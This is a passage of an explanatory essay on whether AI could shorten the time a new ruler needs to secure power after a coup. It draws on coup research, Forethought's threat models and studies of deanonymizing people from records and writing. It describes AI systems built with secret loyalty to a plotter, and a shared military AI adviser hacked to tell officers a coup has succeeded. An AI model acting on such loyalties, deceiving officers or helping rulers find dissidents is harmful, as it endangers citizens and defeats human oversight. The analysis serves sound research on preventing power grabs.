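# How AI could shorten the time between seizing power and securing it

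## What a new ruler must do after seizing power

A seizure of power is a short episode in which a person or group takes control of a state outside its rules. The new ruler is not yet safe, because opponents are still free, officials and soldiers may refuse orders, and nobody in the capital knows much about what people elsewhere are saying or planning. The consolidation period lasts from the seizure until the ruler is very unlikely to be removed by people inside the country. For the ruler's opponents, these months or years are the window of resistance, when they could still reverse the seizure. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence would shorten this period. How much it could do so depends on what rulers have had to do during the period and how long that took.

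### Military coups and executive coups

In a military coup, officers order units to occupy important buildings, intimidate anyone who might object and announce that they now govern. The transfer is abrupt and plainly illegal. In an executive coup, which scholars also call a self-coup or *autogolpe*, someone who already heads the government removes the checks on their own power. They fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and use new laws to move authority to the executive, until the old legal order is gone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, draws this distinction in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His fullest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century, but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. People can disagree about the year in which Venezuela's executive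 coup took place, whereas the date of a military coup is clear.

After a military coup, nearly all the work of consolidating power still has to be done, whereas a head of government who removes the checks on their power one by one has done a good part of that work before anyone can identify a seizure.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that 45 percent of autocratic regimes began with coups, according to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*. Their book, *How Dictatorships Work*, uses a database of 280 such regimes that took power between 1945 and 2010. They count a regime as autocratic if elections do not decide who leads, or if elected leaders have changed the rules to shut out competitors.

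Insiders who already govern seem to succeed at seizing power more often than officers do. *The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin) reports that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed to unseat the incumbent. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) lists 106 attempted self-coups between 1945 and 2020, of which 86, or about four in five, succeeded. The true success rate is probably lower, because a president who quietly drops a plan to extend their term may never be listed as a failure.

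### How a minority can win

Some coups succeed with only a small part of the army behind them because other officers, whatever they think of the government, mostly try to be on the side they expect their fellow soldiers to take. Political scientist Naunihal Singh gives this explanation in his book *Seizing Power*, which covers coups worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and looks closely at seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that an officer who hears a coup is under way mainly wants to avoid a civil war or a fight with fellow soldiers.

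Game theorists call this a coordination game because each player's best choice depends on what the others will choose, and more than one outcome can be stable. If officers all expect each other to defend the government, even those who despise it will defend it, and if they all expect each other to accept the coup, even those who preferred the old government will accept it. A plotter therefore has to convince officers that the others will accept the coup.

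A new ruler needs to create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. Private persuasion does this poorly, because an officer won over in private still does not know about the rest. A radio broadcast can do it, since each listener knows that the other garrisons are listening too. Singh calls this "making a fact". Davidson, retelling the argument to Filan, adds that the claims have to be believable. An announcement that the senior generals support the coup and the old government has fallen will work better than one claiming the whole nation's support, and it becomes more credible with every hour that nobody contradicts it. Common knowledge can also form at a meeting. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of Singh's book among others, describes a meeting of generals at which a few people confidently back the coup, someone asks for objections,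 and nobody wants to be the first to object.

A minority can win when its opponents don't know how many they are. In Davidson's illustration, a tenth of the army moves while two thirds privately favour the incumbent. Those two thirds would crush the attempt if they knew of each other, but finding out is dangerous, because an officer who asks around looks like an opponent of what may already be the new government. The review in Australian Outlook also notes that, in Singh's data, a coup's success is closely associated with the seniority of the people making it.

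Singh's account plays down firepower, and Capozza partly disagrees. *When Coups Win* also models coups as a coordination problem among elites, but in that model the outcome depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre, and extra numbers add nothing. Capozza also cautions against treating the success rate of one half as a measure of how sturdy the targeted governments are. Plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the rate mainly reflects how much risk they will accept.

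On the first day, a new ruler has little more than a widespread belief that resistance is pointless, and must turn that belief into control that can survive setbacks. The expectations that helped the ruler take power can also shift and bring the ruler down. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that the soldiers, who belonged to that society, handed power back. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba took power in a coup, and within months Ibrahim Traoré, until then his ally, removed him. Ali's *Why the Military Promised to Withdraw from Power in Sudan* attributes this partly to the lack of working institutions behind Damiba. Crowds can also shift expectations when each person who turns out makes it safer for the next.

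### Three tasks, and why each took time

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) divides the threats a dictator faces into those from the masses, which it calls the problem of authoritarian control, and those from the elites with whom the dictator rules, which it calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. To manage these threats, a new ruler must find likely opponents, secure the obedience of the people who carry out orders, and watch the population.

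Finding opponents is slow because opponents hide. Many profess support they don't feel, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, and this is at its worst just after a seizure, when everybody congratulates the winner. A ruler who relies on human sources has to work from informers, interrogations and personnel files, and informers may use their position to accuse their own rivals. Purging the wrong person loses the ruler a supporter, but purging a real rival can be more dangerous. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) presents a formal model in which removing a strong rival makes a coup less likely in later years but may provoke one at once, because the others can see who is next. The model predicts that dictators will purge when their rivals are temporarily unable to coordinate well, and Koga finds support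 for this in data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. Much of the delay in a purge therefore comes from waiting for such a moment. Saddam Hussein, one of Koga's examples, removed his rivals gradually by accusing them of plotting, and gave their posts to relatives and members of the Tikriti clan.

Securing obedience takes longer still. A ruler relies on other people to make arrests, guard bridges and collect taxes, and those people can delay orders, leak them or refuse them. Scholars call it defection when officials, police or soldiers refuse orders or join the other side. A ruler can buy these people's loyalty or replace them. Replacing them means finding others who are both loyal and competent, and every dismissal removes someone who knew how the office ran.

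Sudan is a good example of how this goes wrong. After Omar al-Bashir fell in 2019, the transitional government dissolved his National Congress Party, which had held the state together. When Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took full control in the 2021 coup, he had soldiers but no organisation to govern through. He changed the constitution to exclude civilians but, on Ali's reading, could not follow this up because he had no party to do it. Ali estimates that new regimes need years, if not decades, to build such institutions, and Burhan faced an economic crisis that he had to deal with sooner.

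To watch the population, a new ruler needs staff to listen, record what they hear, file it and find it again when it matters. The number of staff needed grows with the number of people watched, and the staff come from that same population and may share its complaints. Rulers who are short of staff watch the capital and leave the rest of the country unwatched. Myanmar's army took power in February 2021 and met protests with violence, and armed revolts followed across the country. As of January 2025, the junta had extended its year-long state of emergency several times and was still losing territory, according to Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories following military coups d’état* (2025).

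These jobs also depend on each other. To carry out a purge, a ruler needs reliable police. To pick reliable police, the ruler must know who is loyal, and that requires people to watch and report. Rulers who relied on human staff therefore could not do everything at once. They started with a small trusted circle and expanded it only as fast as they could test people's loyalty.

### How often new rulers fall

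Most of the danger to a ruler comes from inside the regime. Koga reproduces Svolik's count of the 303 dictators who held power for at least a day and then lost it by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, transitions to democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

The risk of losing power is also highest in the first few years, and then falls steadily. Svolik's list, extended to 2014, includes 149 dictators who took office from 1990 on, and 40 of them lasted less than a year. If the risk was the same every month of that year, the hazard rate (the chance that a ruler in power at the start of a month loses power during that month) was about 2.6 percent. This counts every kind of exit, so the rate of overthrow was lower. The hazard rises again around the fourteenth year, mostly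 because dictators get old. Of those who lasted that long, 57 percent left because of age or ill health.

How a ruler came to power makes a large difference. Zhu compared 141 leaders who entered by coup with 72 who made a self-coup.

| | Entered by coup | Made a self-coup |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Still under observation after 5 years | about a third | nearly three quarters |
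| Still under observation after 10 years | about a seventh | about two fifths |

The lower two rows only approximate survival rates, because some leaders drop out when the records end, not when they lose power. A leader who makes a self-coup has already governed for a while and appointed their own people, so the gap may be due as much to this head start in consolidating power as to the method. That would fit the earlier point about timing.

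Some of the fall in the hazard surely reflects consolidation, as rulers complete the three jobs and become safer. But the average would fall even if no ruler became safer, because weak rulers tend to be removed first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of new rulers are weak and face a constant 10 percent risk of removal each month, while the other half are strong and face a constant 1 percent. The average hazard starts at 5.5 percent. Among the survivors, it falls to 3.2 percent after a year, when most of the weak rulers have gone, and to 1.8 percent after two years, although no ruler's own risk has changed. The published curves mix this sorting with real entrenchment, so estimates of the dangerous period's length taken straight from them will be somewhat wrong.

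A ruler's fall does not necessarily reverse the seizure of power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders take over, someone from the same leadership group steps in and the regime continues, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. The early risk that a new ruler will fall is therefore considerably higher than the chance that the old constitution will be restored. Many juntas do give up power, however. Inclusive Peace puts the average time to a return to civilian rule after a military coup at four years, but warns that the army often keeps much of its influence.

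### Sudden gains after a failed coup

Rulers sometimes consolidate power quickly. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, measuring personalism, or how far the ruler alone controls decisions, appointments and the security forces. They found that personalism rises substantially and quite rapidly after failed coups. To check that the coup was the cause, they used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison country built from a weighted mix of real ones that had no failed coup. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars also frighten rulers, but they did not produce the same jump.

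Timoneda and colleagues argue that a failed coup helps the ruler by revealing who was disloyal, which preference falsification had concealed. It also gives the remaining elites a reason to accept new protective measures, and the ruler's survival makes the next threat less credible. They acknowledge a rival finding by Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell, that failed coups can push rulers towards democratic reform, but argue that sharing power would only make it easier for elites to organise again. Their own evidence concerns the more common case, in which the regime stays a dictatorship and the question is who controls it.

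Koga goes further and argues that a successful coup gives the new ruler the same kind of opening, because elites whose expectations have just been upset cannot readily coordinate against the newcomer. This is in some tension with new rulers' high risk of being ousted early. Both are probably true, because rivals are confused for a short time, and rulers who fail to use that time face them again once they have organized. If so, knowledge of who is loyal often limits how fast a ruler can consolidate power. Rulers have moved fast when they gained that knowledge all at once.

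### Dating the end of consolidation

Political scientists have good definitions of a consolidated ruler, but no good way to date when a ruler became one. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictatorship is contested while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and established once they no longer can. Koga defines a personalist dictatorship in much the same way. But observers learn whether such a threat is credible when someone attempts a coup. A decade without a coup may mean that nobody could have removed the ruler, or that nobody happened to try.

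*Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung 2024), a doctoral thesis at Duke University, treats consolidation as a process rather than an event with a single date. Cheung assembled data on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004, sorted their moves into three broad strategies, and fitted a Markov transition model, which estimates how likely each strategy is to follow from the one a leader is using now. The moves depended on one another more than outside circumstances could explain. Leaders take small steps that make larger ones possible. Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, who faced one of the world's better-organised ruling parties, worked through appointments, rule changes and alternative policy channels from the mid-1980s. His dominance became plain only in 1997–99, when he survived a financial and political crisis and deposed his deputy. The process took over a decade, and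 Cheung can date its visible result much more precisely than its completion.

One could define consolidation as ending when the hazard rate drops below a chosen level and stays there. That definition is workable for a large group of rulers, apart from the sorting problem, but nobody can observe the hazard rate of a single ruler, only whether that ruler is still in power.

Plausible dates for when a ruler finished consolidating power can be many years apart. For Muammar Gaddafi, one could defend 1977, the mid-1980s or some point after 1993. He took power in Libya in September 1969 at the head of a twelve-man Revolutionary Command Council. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and then his last administrative post, and his power seemed to be waning. In 1975 some council members and a group of army officers tried to overthrow him. He cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977.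 In 1980 he needed East German advisers to put down a mutiny at Tobruk. He then built up parallel armed units, survived another coup attempt in 1993, and fell in the civil war of 2011.

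## The argument that AI shortens consolidation

The argument that AI would speed up consolidation rests on four claims:

1. Consolidation is slow because a ruler depends on many people, whose loyalty the ruler has to test, buy or do without.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of those people's work, faster than they can and without their freedom to refuse.
3. The new ruler would control this AI, and opponents would have nothing comparable.
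4. The jobs that AI cannot speed up would not take long enough to keep the ruler in danger.

If all four claims hold, AI would shorten the time between seizing power and securing it.

The writers who come closest to this argument mostly defend the first three claims. They usually ask how a small group could seize power, or how long its rule could last once secure, and give less attention to the time in between. Most of them are also colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. She also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also work at Forethought.

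### Seizing power with few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. This is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental and eventually physical work that a state and an economy now need people for. They estimate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They acknowledge that these capabilities were far beyond those of AI in April 2025, when their report came out.

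"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors for coups. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system is openly built to obey one person or small group. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to buy robot soldiers, the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether his orders or the law should come first. The second is secret loyalty, where a system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent operator. The head of an AI company could have one generation of systems build this loyalty into the next, until systems that share it end up in the army. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI.

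AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a plotter help only if the army or the government already relies on AI. Exclusive access could help even where neither does, because a small group could use its better systems to hack, plan or design weapons. The risk factors also reinforce one another. For example, a leader with exclusive access could ask an AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army and whether those systems would support a coup.

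AI could help plotters with the problem Naunihal Singh describes, which is persuading officers that other officers will accept the coup. Plotters could use AI to do without the officers or to deceive them. Forethought imagines an army in which nearly all the staff consult the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This could create common knowledge much as a radio broadcast does, provided officers know that their colleagues use the same adviser.

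A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests that drones in a small fraction of the military might be enough if the plotter also controlled information well enough to make the outcome look inevitable. She accepts that armies are often slow to buy new technology, but this worries her more than it reassures her, because an army with little practice at vetting AI may then adopt it in a rush.

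Other writers apply the argument only to seizing power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, also holds that a small group could stage a coup without the many human conspirators needed in the past. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI would remove a country's need for an empowered citizenry, and that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. These are reasons to expect more coup attempts, but they have little bearing on how long a successful plotter would remain vulnerable.

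### Keeping power without them

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought paper, says less about the period after a coup than about the coup itself, but makes large claims about it. It argues that strikes and civil disobedience might fail because AI systems could take over the strikers' work. The new ruler could then replace the coup's supporters, even the closest allies, and might rule indefinitely by having AI systems pursue the same goals far into the future.

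The claim about supporters matters most because most overthrown dictators fall to regime insiders. A ruler who needed no insiders would avoid this threat. But the ruler still needs them until AI systems can do their jobs, and they can foresee being replaced, much as the rivals in Koga's model foresee being purged. AI could therefore leave a ruler safer than any previous dictator, but only after a transition at least as dangerous as consolidating power without AI. Forethought does not estimate how long that transition would take.

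*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper from outside Forethought, supports the claim that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on others. It says that police, soldiers and intelligence officers restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders and, if the government antagonises them too much, can overthrow it or stand by while others do. AI could weaken both restraints, and a state with advanced enough systems might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. The paper analyses a slow loss of human influence without a seizure of power, so it doesn't show how quickly a new ruler could secure power.

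Hadshar treats seizures of power as one of three routes to extreme concentration, alongside wealth and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. She thinks extreme concentration would be hard to reverse. Once machines do all the economic and military work, she writes, "strikes and uprisings won’t have any bite". A government run by AI could keep a dictator's values in force after the dictator's death, and a state that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies to fear. She also warns that there may be a long path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future. Making all those decisions would require far more power than controlling one country, so a ruler could consolidate power at home long before then.

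She doubts that power will become so concentrated, partly because power-seekers who suspect that AI might turn on them will be less willing to use it for a seizure. The same suspicion would presumably make a cautious new ruler slow to dismiss human guards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss gaining power and keeping it separately. Automated armies and bureaucracies appear in both discussions, because they could carry out a coup and then let the ruler govern with a much smaller coalition. The discussion of keeping power adds lie detection, surveillance that identifies dissenters, and AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers. A regime could store a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance could also expose coup plotters. The same system that protects a new ruler could therefore have protected the old government,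 so a great deal depends on who controls it on the day of the seizure.

Most of these claims concern how secure a ruler could eventually become. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Anyone who claims that AI shortens consolidation also has to explain why they would fail soon. In Hadshar's account, their failure depends on automation. People lose the power to strike when they no longer have jobs, and armed resistance becomes hopeless when the military is fully automated. Seizing the capital does not bring about either condition. She also thinks that manual work may become more valuable before machines take it over, in which case a ruler who seized power during that period would face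 workers with more leverage than usual.

Nobody knows when full automation might arrive. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. She adds that many people expect AI to be able to do all human tasks much sooner than 2047.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism do not necessarily depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. These features include the merging of large data sets, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. A ruler might therefore use AI to find and watch people faster long before machines could replace the police. Forethought's demanding assumptions matter most for the claim that a ruler could do without human subordinates.

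### Checks that work at human speed

Hadshar comes closest to an argument about speed itself in her interview with 80,000 Hours. She argues that laws, institutions and social norms evolved over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed with human abilities, and that a ruler with a vast AI workforce might get around them. Almost everyone would want to stop this, but she gives two main reasons they might fail. Events could move too fast for institutions to respond, and people could fail to understand what was happening, partly because the powerful had better AI and partly because the powerful were deliberately confusing everyone else. She puts more weight on the second danger than Davidson does, though both take it seriously.

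MacAskill and Moorhouse call the underlying problem asymmetric acceleration. Speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. They ask readers to imagine the past century's technological change happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In another version, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. A court that needs six weeks to hear a challenge to an emergency decree will still need six weeks, however much a ruler's AI systems can do in that time.

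The asymmetry does not always favour the ruler. A new ruler also has to persuade people, and may have to wait for factories to build robots or technicians to install equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields that rely on slow experiments, and it would probably speed up a ruler's tasks just as unevenly. AI could sort records in minutes, but winning over a suspicious garrison could take as long as before. Asymmetric acceleration therefore helps a ruler most when the remaining work is mostly computation and the opposition has to act through meetings, courts and elections.

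### How much a shorter period would help a ruler

A simple model gives a sense of what is at stake. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of these authors. Suppose the hazard rate starts at h per month and falls in a straight line to zero over T months, when consolidation ends. On a graph, the hazard forms a triangle of height h and length T, so its area, the ruler's total exposure, is hT/2. The chance that someone removes the ruler during the period is then

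1 − exp(−hT/2)

where exp is the exponential function, which accounts for the fact that only a ruler who is still in power can lose it. With a starting hazard of 4 percent and a period of 24 months, the chance of removal is about 38 percent. If AI cuts the period to six months and changes nothing else, the chance falls to about 11 percent.

The 24-month case is fairly close to the historical record. Its hazard averages 3 percent a month over the first year, compared with the 2.6 percent implied by Svolik's list, which counts every kind of exit. The model is less realistic later, because real rulers still face some danger after two years.

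In the formula, the chance of removal depends only on the product of h and T. A ruler who took the full 24 months but began with a hazard of 1 percent would also face an 11 percent chance of removal. AI could protect a ruler just as well by making each month safer as by reducing the number of dangerous months, and much of what Forethought and Hadshar describe would make each month safer.

How far T could fall depends on the critical path, the chain of tasks that takes longest to finish. Suppose a ruler works on three tasks at once. Finding opponents takes 12 months, securing obedience takes 24 and setting up surveillance takes 12. AI then cuts these times to 1, 18 and 6 months. The total work falls by nearly half, from 48 months to 25, but consolidation only shortens from 24 months to 18 because securing obedience still takes that long. The chance of removal falls only from 38 to 30 percent.

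In this example, a ruler who could find every opponent in an afternoon would be no safer than one who needed a month. If AI also cut the time for securing obedience to three months, surveillance would become the slowest task and consolidation would take six months. The argument needs its fourth claim because we can infer little about the total time from evidence that AI does one task much faster, unless the other tasks are also shown to speed up.

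### When speed backfires, and when tasks depend on each other

These calculations assume that a fast ruler starts with the same hazard as a slow one, but fast repression could raise it. Mass arrests may provoke resistance from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Officers who learn that machines will soon replace them have a reason to act while they still command troops. A sudden crackdown also gives everyone the same signal on the same day, which a gradual executive coup avoids. In the model, a ruler who consolidates power in six months instead of 24 gains nothing if the rush raises the starting hazard from 4 percent to 16 percent, because the chance of removal is 38 percent in both cases.

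Speed could also lower the hazard, because a ruler who could identify and remove rivals within days might act before they recover from the confusion that follows a coup. But the purges in Koga's data happened at human speed, so they are a poor guide to how an army would react to hundreds of arrests in one night.

The critical-path example has a different weakness, since it lets the three tasks run side by side. In practice a ruler needs some results from one task to carry out another. If each task had to wait for the one before it, the same invented numbers would give a different picture:

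| How the tasks run | Length without AI | Length with AI | Chance of removal without AI | Chance of removal with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 24 months | 18 months | 38% | 30% |
| One after another | 48 months | 25 months | 62% | 39% |

When the tasks run one after another, consolidation takes longer, but AI also helps more, because time saved on any task shortens the whole period. If the tasks depend on one another, the hazard might also stay near its starting level until the last one is complete, instead of falling steadily. For example, a list of opponents does not protect a ruler whose police refuse to arrest them. At a constant hazard of 4 percent a month, the chance of removal over 18 months would be 51 percent, compared with 30 percent in the straight-line version.

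A ruler needs reliable police to find out who is disloyal, but has to know who is disloyal to choose reliable police. Doing either job faster does not give the ruler a place to start. A large workforce of AI systems that the ruler could trust from the first day would. It could replace the few trusted people past rulers started with, and it might shorten consolidation more than any improvement in a single task. The systems would have to be in place already or arrive very soon after the seizure. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three require the army to have deployed such systems beforehand, and in the fourth the plotter builds an automated force in secret. In all four, much of the work of securing obedience comes before the coup, so the period after it could be short even if the whole process is not.

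## Finding likely opponents in government and commercial data

Past rulers relied largely on informers to find hidden opponents. Governments and companies now hold records of where people work, travel, bank and worship, and much of what they write. To use these records, a new ruler would have to obtain them, match them to named people, infer what those people think and whom they know, rank the names and act on the ranking. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

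### Obtaining the records

A ruler who takes over a working state also takes over its files. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, it found one of the most complete population registers in Europe. For ordinary administration, municipalities kept a card for every resident that listed their religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did so. Amsterdam's city statisticians then drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. Deportations began in July 1942. By the end of the war, about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands were dead, roughly three quarters of the Jewish population and a much larger share than in Belgium or France. Historians usually treat the register as one cause among several, including the strength of the SS in the occupation government and the cooperation of the Dutch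 police.

The occupiers were looking for people of a certain ancestry, so they did not have to work out what anyone believed. Even so, the first deportations came a year and a half after the registration order. The occupiers spent much of that time organising transport and isolating people they had already listed, and a faster search would not have sped up either task.

The Taliban inherited much newer records when they took Kabul in August 2021. MIT Technology Review reported that a payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records, each with some forty details about a person, including the names of relatives and of elders who had vouched for recruits. The United States had paid for the system partly to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. American forces also left behind handheld devices for scanning irises and fingerprints. In November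 2021 Human Rights Watch estimated that the Taliban had killed or abducted more than 100 former police and intelligence officers in four provinces, and said they had used abandoned employment records to find some of their targets. The Taliban also used an older method, telling former soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety and then detaining some of those who came.

AI helps only a little with this step. It can read scanned documents and convert old databases, but it cannot make an unwilling official hand over a password. The leader of a military coup may face officials who lock or wipe their systems. A head of government carrying out an executive coup has controlled those officials for years, and in a democracy the main obstacle is the law.

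### Combining and buying records in the United States

After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. Other laws keep other federal databases separate. President Trump's administration has tried to connect them. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to open their unclassified records to designated federal officials and to eliminate "information silos". In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued.

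In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses, from tax records, of up to 1.28 million people suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reports that the IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge's injunction stopped it. The procedure accepted any five-digit or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the injunction. The judges objected that the procedure reviewed millions of records automatically, with no individual checks, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. DOGE also appears to have been involved, and another court has ordered it to disclose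 its internal communications about the deal, as The New Republic's *Judge Rules Trump’s Defense of IRS-ICE Agreement Is “Weak Sauce”* describes.

The law is less settled than that ruling suggests. In February 2026 a different panel of the same court had refused to block the sharing in a case brought by immigrants' groups. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*, the panel found that the tax code lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations if it receives a valid request, but gave no opinion on whether the agencies' agreement was lawful. So the courts have blocked one bulk transfer because of how the agencies carried it out, but have not set a general rule against linking federal databases.

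The case was about immigration enforcement, but a legal challenge to a search for political opponents would face the same problem of timing. The IRS disclosed the addresses in the summer of 2025, and the appeals court did not rule until September 2026. The judges noted that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy".

Governments can also buy data. Commercial data covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person, according to a report for the Director of National Intelligence declassified in 2023. US agencies have bought location data from phones and have argued that they need no warrant for something any customer can buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to require court orders for such purchases, but the Senate did not.

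In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a credit union robbery got a warrant requiring Google to produce anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages and obtained three names. A similar request covering a city square on the day of a demonstration would give a government a list of demonstrators. The U.S. Supreme Court held that acquiring such data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as protecting highly sensitive data that people did not share in order for a company to use it.

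Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the ruling does not ban police access to location histories. The ruling also concerned data that police had demanded under a warrant, so it does not decide whether an agency may buy the same data from a broker. And it protects people only while the government obeys the courts, which a ruler carrying out an executive coup may no longer do.

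### Linking records to people

Officials can make little use of a list of opponents unless they can quickly look up the person in front of them. In Venezuela, a program called Maisanta made this possible. Between November 2002 and December 2003, the opposition organised three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, put the names from the first petition on his website two months after the signing, and later added the others. In the spring of 2004, someone compiled the December 2003 signatures into Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official could enter an identity card number and see the person's name, address and date of birth, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in certain social programmes. After Chávez won the recall vote in August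 2004, the program spread through the public sector.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) matched the lists to Venezuela's national household survey to find out whether signers suffered economically. The matching used date of birth, sex and local district, which usually identified either one person or several who had all signed in the same way. The paper compared signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006. The gaps in wages and employment were steady until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The version published in 2011 puts the employment effect at 1.3 points. Non-signers' wages did not fall in the same way in the sectors and occupations where signers were common, so an ordinary economic shock is an unlikely explanation.

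Almost all the harm fell on people who had signed in December 2003. Their earnings dropped by about 9 percent, while people who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss, although their names had also been online. Hsieh and colleagues blame Maisanta, a program that contained only the December names. That explanation is likelier than the December signers being more committed opponents, because those who had also signed an earlier petition lost no more than those who had signed only in December. It seems that millions of people escaped punishment because nobody had put their signatures into a convenient program, which anyone with a modern AI system could now build in an afternoon.

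Language models can also link anonymous writing to the person who wrote it, which clerks could seldom do. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models identified who wrote anonymised scientific text 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for human researchers under the same conditions.

Newer models are better at identifying who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. The conference had never made the reviews or their authors public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model also gave the right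 username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 percent of those by very active users. On the public texts, which included the Reddit comments, it stated a confidence of at least 25 percent for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were correct.

In other experiments, models could search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent identified 226 of them, or 67 percent. The names it offered were right 90 percent of the time, and each attempt cost between one and four dollars. In a larger test, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. Their system found 45 percent of the matches, and 99 percent of the matches it offered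 were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent.

A famous study developed a method for identifying people from their supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the same problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the hardest version, the agents recovered 79 percent of identities, compared with 56 percent for a classical method. Using the agents also takes far less expertise. A government that once reserved this work for a few important targets could now try it on many people.

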